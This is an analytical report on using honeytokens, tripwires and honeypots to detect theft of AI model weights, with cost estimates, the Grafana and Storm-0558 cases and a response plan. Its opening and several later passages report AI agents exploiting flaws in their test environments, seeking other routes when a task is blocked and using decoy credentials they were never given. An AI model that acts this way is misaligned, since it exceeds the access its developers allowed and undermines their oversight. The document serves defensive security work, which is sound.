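AI developers run large numbers of agents inside their own networks. Anthropic says its internal use of autonomous agents had reached a scale that traditional access controls and monitoring weren't built for. Some of these agents explore beyond their task. The company reviewed recent tests of unreleased models and found that they had exploited various mistakes in how their isolated environments were set up, without compromising anything outside them. It also warns its testing partners that agents often look for other ways to finish a task when the intended way is impossible.

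A coding agent whose own key has expired may therefore try a honeytoken it finds nearby, though how often this would happen is a guess. If a developer runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and this happens in one of every 100,000, it would add three alerts a month to the 10 in the example. If it happens in one of every 10,000, it would add 30 and quadruple the total.

Before committing to deception, a developer can measure how often agent sessions use planted keys. It could plant a few dozen keys, record every use for a month and page staff only when a use comes from somewhere suspicious. If none of 300,000 agent sessions used a key, the true rate would probably be below one in 100,000.

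Exempting agents from the alarm would be as risky as exempting scanners. The developer should instead tell all its agents never to use a credential they weren't given for the task. This should reduce false alarms without revealing that any decoys exist, and an agent that uses a honeytoken anyway has broken a clear rule. Each alert should also identify the agent's session, so that an analyst or another AI model can read what the agent was doing. With a good record, checking such an alert might take minutes instead of two hours.

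Researchers cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. They look through shared storage for old results, datasets and checkpoints, so a fake checkpoint will attract curious researchers as well as intruders. A false key is likely to cause fewer false alarms, because people open unfamiliar files all the time but have little reason to log in with a key that isn't theirs. But it is also less likely to catch careful intruders, since the warned participants in the Tularosa study were less likely to try stolen credentials.

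Infrastructure at an AI developer changes quickly. Anthropic's hardening effort removed old configurations and shared services within a few months, and in October 2026 Anthropic added security goals for its own data centres as it sped up their construction. A decoy that imitates a service the company has just shut down will confuse employees and alert intruders to the deception. If each reorganisation requires half an hour of work per decoy, 50 decoys take 25 hours and 500 take 250.

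AI models can probably do most of that updating. A model could read the current list of servers and naming rules, rewrite the false keys to match and suggest where to put them, much as one published generator already tailors fakes to an organisation. This might cut the 12 days of annual upkeep in the table to two or three. Models could save more time on high-interaction honeypots, because they could also invent the user accounts, messages and job history.

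A decoy generator doesn't save all the work, because an engineer still has to make sure that each generated key opens nothing and that its alarm works. The generator also holds the location of every decoy, so a thief who gets into it or its logs learns the whole plan. The developer would have to protect the generator about as carefully as the plan itself, and run it outside the shared systems that most employees can search.

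### Risks that decoys create

An intruder can use a badly isolated honeypot to attack other machines. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, describes 14 fake AI servers that his company, Vectoral, put on the internet to collect data for its fraud-detection product. Three visitors tried to scan the company's internal network through a function for downloading models. In about 40 requests, visitors tried to build a "model" out of a system file, such as the one that stores password data. In others, they tried to replace the model the server offered. If a developer's employee or agent connected to such a decoy by mistake, a replaced model could send back harmful instructions.

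A developer that puts a capable AI model in a decoy might also end up helping the intruder it is watching. The security company Sekoia ran a fake server for Flowise, a platform that connects AI models to databases and other tools. An intruder stole the credentials stored there and tried to turn the server's AI agent into an assistant for attacks.

Developers can largely avoid these problems by using tripwires such as false keys, which open nothing and so give an intruder nothing to control. A high-interaction honeypot needs its own account and network, a weak model and a block on outgoing connections, and it must not contain real credentials.

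False assurance is harder to notice. Managers may take a year without alerts as a sign that nobody has broken in, when the decoys have actually stopped working or were badly configured from the start, a risk identified in the British trials. If each decoy has a 2 percent chance of silently failing in any month and nobody checks, 22 percent will have failed after one year and 38 percent after two. Testing them every three months keeps the figure below about 6 percent. The security chief should report how many decoys passed their last test and never present the absence of alerts as an achievement.

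Decoys can also damage trust. An employee who opens an interesting file and gets a call from security may feel that the company set a trap for its own staff. This matters for security as well as morale, because colleagues are often the first to notice an insider. RAND cites a US defence department study which found that, in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Staff who resent the security team may be less likely to report such behaviour.

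The developer can tell all employees that decoys exist without saying where they are, and promise not to punish anyone who touches one by accident. RAND already recommends making it easy and blameless to report a lost device. Attackers would learn almost nothing new from the announcement. The company should also avoid decoys designed to tempt its staff, such as a fake folder of colleagues' salaries, because a decoy meant for intruders doesn't need to test employees' integrity. RAND does suggest occasional integrity tests at SL4 and says some kinds deter misconduct, but it is unclear how well they predict who will steal.

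Decoys on the open internet mostly produce noise. Vectoral's 14 servers received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks, and the first malicious one came within five hours. About three-quarters of the requests only checked which models were available or whether the server was working, and Lenhard found that about 6 percent of the addresses were ever used to prompt a model. An analyst who spent one minute on each address would need 189 hours, more than a month of full-time work, and would mainly learn what automated scanners do. A company that sells fraud detection can use such data, but an AI developer that wants to protect its weights should keep its decoys inside the network, where outsiders have to break in to reach them. If it runs any on the internet for research, it should not send their alerts to the on-call team.

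## What an earlier warning of weight theft is worth

Fifty tripwires would take an AI developer about 50 days of work in the first year. Whether they are worth that time depends on how many thefts their alerts prevent. An alert prevents a theft only if staff believe it and cut off the intruder's access before the intruder has copied enough of the weights to be useful.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper, expresses this condition in terms of time. The time until detection plus the time until an effective countermeasure must be shorter than the time until harm. Suppose harm takes *h* hours on average, detection takes *d* hours on average, and the countermeasure always takes *m* hours. If harm and detection are independent, and each is equally likely at any moment, the chance of preventing the harm is:

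*h*/(*h* + *d*) × e^(−*m*/*h*)

In the paper's example, *h* is 50 seconds and *d* is 10 seconds. An immediate response prevents 83 percent of the harm, but a 30-second delay cuts that to 46 percent. The percentages would be the same if all three times were in hours or days. With the 30-second delay, detecting intruders twice as fast would raise the share of harm prevented only to 50 percent, while halving the delay would raise it to 62 percent.

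Engineers who protect nuclear sites use a similar calculation, EASI, to estimate the chance that guards arrive before an intruder finishes (*PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*). In *Path Analysis* (2011), a training exercise, an imaginary saboteur needs a little over five minutes to reach the plutonium in a reactor building and set explosives. Guards who take 146 seconds to respond have a 54 percent chance of interrupting him. Cutting their response time to 90 seconds raises the chance to 88 percent, and adding barriers around the plutonium that delay him another two minutes raises it to 99 percent. Adding another sensor to the inner fence after that makes no measurable difference.

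Trainees in the exercise also have to find the last point at which an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond. For model weights, this point depends on the egress limit, which caps how fast a thief can copy them out. If a developer needs six hours to respond and the thief can copy everything in 13 minutes, the alarm has to come almost six hours before he starts copying. If copying takes two months, an alarm several weeks into the transfer is early enough.

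### The five chances

The yearly risk that decoys remove is the product of five chances:

- that someone makes a serious attempt to steal the weights
- that the developer's other sensors miss it
- that the intruder touches a decoy in time
- that staff act on the alert
- that their response beats the transfer

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a serious attempt each year and other sensors miss half of these attempts, leaving a 5 percent annual chance of an undetected one. If 40 percent of those intruders touch a decoy, and the developer stops 80 percent of the thefts it is alerted to, decoys reduce the annual risk of theft by 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.80, or 1.6 percentage points. The 80 percent combines the chance that staff act on a real alert with the chance that they act quickly enough, which might be 90 percent and 89 percent.

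An attacker who knows about the decoys might touch one only 10 percent of the time, which lowers the benefit to 0.4 points. If the attacker doesn't know about them, but the developer has no egress limit and stops only 5 percent of the thefts it is alerted to, the benefit is 0.1 points.

All these percentages are invented, and multiplying them can give the wrong answer even if each is right on average. An intruder who evades other sensors is probably careful, so he is also more likely to avoid decoys. Suppose half of all intruders are careless and half are careful. Other sensors miss 10 percent of the careless ones and 90 percent of the careful ones, so they still miss half overall. Decoys catch 70 percent of the careless and 10 percent of the careful, so they still catch 40 percent overall. But decoys catch only 16 percent of the intruders whom other sensors miss, and the benefit falls from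 1.6 points to 0.64. A developer should therefore estimate how often decoys catch intruders who have already evaded everything else.

The formula leaves out deterrence. If decoys deterred one would-be thief in ten, they would cut the risk of undetected theft by another 0.5 points. A leading state that badly wants the weights is unlikely to give up because of decoys.

### Decoys compared with hardening

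If an engineer spends a year (220 working days) on hardening that prevents a tenth of the same undetected thefts, that removes 0.5 points of risk. The table compares this with 50 tripwires, which take 50 days.

| Measure | Intruders who touch a decoy | Stopped once alerted | Points removed a year | Points per 100 days of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tripwires, unaware attacker, egress limit | 40% | 80% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
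| Tripwires, informed attacker, egress limit | 10% | 80% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Tripwires, unaware attacker, no egress limit | 40% | 5% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tripwires, informed attacker, no egress limit | 10% | 5% | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| A year of hardening | – | – | 0.5 | 0.23 |

Against an informed attacker, hardening removes slightly more risk in total, but with an egress limit in place, the tripwires remove more than three times as much risk per day of work. Without an egress limit, hardening is the better use of time whether or not the attacker is informed, though only slightly better if the attacker is unaware.

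The chance of an attempt and the share that other sensors miss don't affect this ranking, because they raise or lower both benefits equally. Someone who puts the yearly risk of an attempt at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 30 percent can still agree on what to buy next. With an egress limit, tripwires beat this hardening as long as at least 3 percent of intruders touch one. Against an informed attacker, they beat it if the developer stops at least 23 percent of the thefts it is alerted to.

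The ranking can also reverse when hardening takes less time. Some jobs, such as deleting a forgotten copy of the weights, take far less than 220 days. A job that prevents a tenth of the undetected thefts and takes less than about 62 days is a better use of time than tripwires against an informed attacker. The estimate of 0.5 points is also too low for hardening, because it leaves out thefts that hardening would prevent but other sensors would notice too late.

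Hardening can sometimes remove a risk completely. *Game Petri Nets* (2026) presents a formal model in which decoys make an attack less rewarding, but the attacker still has a three in four chance of reaching the real data. Adding a guard, a rule that makes the final step impossible, reduces that chance to zero. Few real controls are this complete, though deleting a file comes close.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) compared hardening with and without decoys. An AI agent attacked a mock database whose debugging page leaked a real key. It stole the records in all 20 unprotected sessions, and in none of the 20 after Ghifiardi closed the leak. In another 20 sessions, Ghifiardi put a honeytoken where the leaked key had been. The agent again stole nothing, and the system cut it off in 19 of the 20. The decoy therefore added detection but no measurable prevention.

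The agent in that experiment ran on a small model, and the database had one weakness, which Ghifiardi knew about. A developer should fix any weakness it knows about. Decoys are meant for weaknesses it doesn't know about, and the comparison didn't include any of those. In an earlier run, with the real key still exposed, an agent ignored the decoys elsewhere on the server, took the key and used it. Developers should therefore put decoys where an intruder has to look, rather than where an easier route lets it avoid them.

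The first tripwires are worth more than later ones, since an intruder who avoids the first 50 will probably avoid 50 more of the same kind. If another 50 raised the share of informed attackers who touch one from 10 to 12 percent, they would remove only 0.08 points, or 0.16 per 100 days. That is less than hardening removes, so the developer should stop at the first 50. General spending rules don't help much with this decision. The economists Gordon and Loeb proposed a well-known limit on security spending, about 37 percent of the expected loss, but *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* shows that diminishing returns alone don't imply such a limit.

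A staffed programme would have to achieve much more. Five high-interaction honeypots take 630 staff days a year, so they would have to remove about 1.4 points to match hardening. Even if the developer stopped 80 percent of the intruders it was alerted to, the honeypots would have to expose about 40 percent of the informed attackers who had avoided the tripwires, and the red-team experiments give no reason to expect that.

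### Why decoys and egress limits work better together

An egress limit gives the developer time to act on an alert, and a decoy gives it another chance to get one. The next table shows the yearly risk of theft with and without each. It assumes that the developer's other sensors detect half of theft attempts, that the attacker doesn't know about the decoys, and that an egress limit alone doesn't stop an undetected theft.

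| | Without decoys | With decoys | Points removed by decoys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without an egress limit | 9.75% | 9.65% | 0.1 |
| With an egress limit | 6.0% | 4.4% | 1.6 |
| Points removed by the egress limit | 3.75 | 5.25 | |

The egress limit does far more than the decoys in either case, because it also makes every other alarm more useful. A developer that has neither should start with the limit. Hardening prevents a share of whatever risk remains, so if it stops a tenth of all thefts, it removes almost a full point when the developer has neither decoys nor a limit, but less than half a point when it has both.

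Decoys add most when copying takes days or months, since a much tighter limit defeats the thief even if nobody notices him. Decoys can also work without a limit if they reveal the thief early. The 5 percent in the example assumes that he touches a decoy shortly before he starts copying. If he instead touches a decoy key two weeks before he finds the weights, even a slow team may stop him.

Another of Ghifiardi's tests shows why a fast response isn't enough. The attacker had a valid key, so access control had already failed, and it exported data before touching a decoy. When it then logged in to a honeypot, the system refused its next export within 303 milliseconds. That would have made no difference if the first export had contained everything the attacker wanted. If the target had been model weights under a tight egress limit, the attacker would have got almost nothing before the cut-off.

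### Two intrusions that an alarm exposed

In April 2025, Grafana Labs, a company that makes monitoring software, used honeytokens to catch an attacker. Honeytokens are false keys that send an alert when someone tries them. The attacker exploited a badly configured automated task on GitHub, a site that stores source code, and extracted some of the company's credentials, including a honeytoken. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how the attacker then ran TruffleHog, a tool that checks whether stolen keys work. This set off an alert that showed where the attacker had got in.

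It was a Saturday, but Grafana had engineers awake in several time zones. According to Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025), a review published in May, the engineers shut down credentials, access and automated tasks, and paused all software deployments. The company says it contained the intrusion "within minutes" and found no changes to its code and no access to production systems or customer data.

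In this case, the attacker used the decoy after breaking in, and staff believed the alert and acted on it in time. The attacker tested stolen keys in bulk with TruffleHog, a well-known tool that can identify free decoy tokens without trying them, so it helped that Grafana had paid for tokens that are harder to detect. A careful intelligence officer would avoid testing keys this way, and Grafana Labs itself warns that tokens alone aren't enough against advanced attackers.

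A year later Grafana had a warning and still lost its code. It detected an attack through a compromised software package on 11 May 2026 and quickly replaced many GitHub credentials, but it missed one. The attackers used that credential to enter the company's code repositories and demanded a ransom on 16 May, as Grafana Labs reported. Staff had wrongly decided that one automated task was unaffected. In the formula, this is a failure of the response, which better decoys would not have fixed. The company then concentrated on finer access controls, short-lived credentials and more alerts, according to Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*.

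The US State Department caught a much more capable attacker in June 2023 using an alert it had written itself, rather than a decoy. Storm-0558, a group linked to the Chinese government, had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge logins to email accounts. The alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", used a log of every program that read a mailbox and flagged unusual ones, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry. The alert had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but staff investigated anyway.

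The alert showed that a company or agency can catch a state group by watching the assets the group wants. CISA judged that the intruders couldn't have read the mail this way without leaving entries in the log. A thief can avoid a decoy but has to read the model weights to take them, so an AI developer should have an alert for any unfamiliar program that reads the real weights. This alert would come only when copying is about to begin, so it depends on an egress limit even more than a decoy does.

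The State Department's warning came too late to prevent all the damage. The intruders had been reading email since at least mid-May, and they took about 60,000 messages from the department. Staff called Microsoft on 16 June, the day of the alerts, but Microsoft didn't invalidate the stolen key until 24 June. In the last few days before it did, the intruders got into six more of the department's accounts. A thief limited to copying 50 GB of weights a month would get about 13 GB in eight days, but without that limit he would have the whole model over a fast link.

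After Microsoft invalidated it, the key worked much like a honeytoken. No legitimate system was using it, so any attempt to sign a login with it had to come from the intruders. Storm-0558 kept trying, which helped Microsoft work out how far the intrusion had spread. This is evidence that a state group will use a key that has become a trap. But the group had already been discovered, and it had good reason to trust a key that had worked for weeks.

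Neither case shows a decoy detecting a leading state service, which would be the best evidence for deception. An organisation would probably keep such a success secret, so a lack of published cases would be only weak evidence that decoys fail against these attackers.

### A response prepared in advance

A developer can shorten its response by deciding in advance what each alarm justifies. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) notes that human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the time in a coordinated response. Software can take the first steps without approval if they are cheap and easy to reverse. A plan might look like this:

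| Alarm | Automatic response, within seconds | On-call staff, within an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone touches one decoy | Suspend the account or AI agent for 15 minutes | Find out what it was doing, then extend or lift the suspension |
| The same account touches a second decoy, or one near the weights | Also stop large transfers from the weight servers | Cut those servers' outside links and revoke every key the intruder could have read |
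| An unknown program reads the real weights | Cut the weight servers' outside links | Take affected models offline, replace their keys and call the authorities |

The 15-minute suspension comes from Ghifiardi's experiments, where a response that does little harm when it's wrong proved useful. In one test, the system cut off a legitimate AI agent that had the correct key but used the honeytoken instead. At one false alert a month, such suspensions would interrupt somebody's work for three hours a year. Taking a popular model offline every month would do far more harm. An intruder who learned that a single decoy shuts down the service could also trigger the shutdown on purpose.

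Shutting down may be justified even when a theft is unlikely. Suppose an hour offline costs $10 million, a theft would cost $10 billion, and the shutdown would certainly stop it. Shutting down is then worth it if the chance of a theft in progress exceeds 0.1 percent. If one decoy alert in 480 is real, as in the earlier illustration, a single alert puts the chance at about 0.2 percent, which is enough to justify a shutdown. The developer should stop large transfers first, which costs much less and gives staff time to investigate. But senior managers should agree on a threshold for a shutdown beforehand, because an engineer alone at night may hesitate to take the company's main product offline.

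Staff also have to decide whether to cut an intruder off or watch him. After the Storm-0558 intrusion, Britain's NCSC had to balance disabling compromised systems against leaving them running for analysis. If a thief could finish copying the weights at any moment, the developer should cut him off first and study the intrusion later. It should cut all links to the weights at once, because an intruder who loses one account will know he has been discovered and may use another to take what he can.

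The developer has to revoke every key the intruder could have read, as Grafana's missed credential shows. This requires a current list of which keys open which systems, and a way to replace them all quickly. The developer should also expect the intruder to try to get back in. As soon as Microsoft invalidated the stolen key, Storm-0558 tried to regain access through phishing, which uses messages to trick people into giving up their passwords.

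The authorities have legal powers that a company lacks. In the State Department's case, the US government used legal process to obtain a copy of a server the intruders had rented, which revealed another compromised account. CISA and the FBI also analysed the evidence. But Microsoft put off contacting CISA until it was more certain about what had happened. A developer can avoid that delay by agreeing in advance whom to call, what evidence is enough and which records it will share.

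When the developer secretly sets off decoys to test its analysts, it can also measure how long they take to cut the links at night or at a weekend, which a written plan doesn't show. Such a drill should reveal faults like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, when a weekend alert failed to page anyone.

### Learning of a theft too late

Once a thief has a working copy of the weights, an alert can't get them back. RAND says it is important to plan for the harm after a theft, but leaves that planning out of its 2024 report. A late warning still has some value, because the developer and others can limit the harm.

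An earlier warning can let the developer protect its next model. Suppose it finishes a new model every three months, and an intruder copies each one on completion, starting with one that is already finished. The intruder gets five models if nobody notices for 14 months, as in the SolarWinds operation, but only one if an alert exposes him after two months. When newer models quickly overtake older ones, protecting later models may be most of the value of a warning that comes after the first theft.

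A late warning can also help if the stolen copy is encrypted and the thief doesn't yet have the key. The developer can make the stolen file useless by encrypting its own copy with a new key and destroying every copy of the old key, including any in backups.

Governments and software makers can prepare for how the thief may use the model. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can run its own copy to find the same flaws and report them before the thief exploits them. This takes time, so learning of the theft after a week is much better than after a year. Preparation is harder if the model could help someone make a weapon, because software patches don't prevent that.

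An early warning also helps the intruder's other victims. After the State Department's call, Microsoft found that Storm-0558 had broken into 21 other organisations and more than 500 individual accounts. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft a week later that it had been breached. A similar alert at one AI developer could expose intruders at its competitors, a benefit the developer would leave out when calculating its own budget.

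Whether decoys rank above hardening can depend on how much a late warning is worth. In the case with an unaware attacker and no egress limit, intruders who touch a decoy account for 2 points of yearly risk. The developer stops only 0.1 points and learns of the other 1.9 too late to prevent the theft. If a late warning is worth a tenth as much as prevention, the benefit of the decoys rises from 0.1 to 0.29 points. That is equivalent to removing 0.58 points per 100 days of work, more than twice as much as hardening removes. Even if a late warning is worth only 1 percent as much as prevention, decoys are about as effective per day of work as hardening.

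Honeytokens can give a late warning even if nobody noticed the break-in. Weinberg notes that a false credential can reveal the attacker's infrastructure when someone uses it after the theft. A developer could store a false cloud key in the same folder as its weights, so a thief who copies the whole folder takes the key too. A careful state would probably study the files on an isolated machine and never try the key. A criminal who bought the files might try it, and the developer would then learn that its weights were probably stolen.
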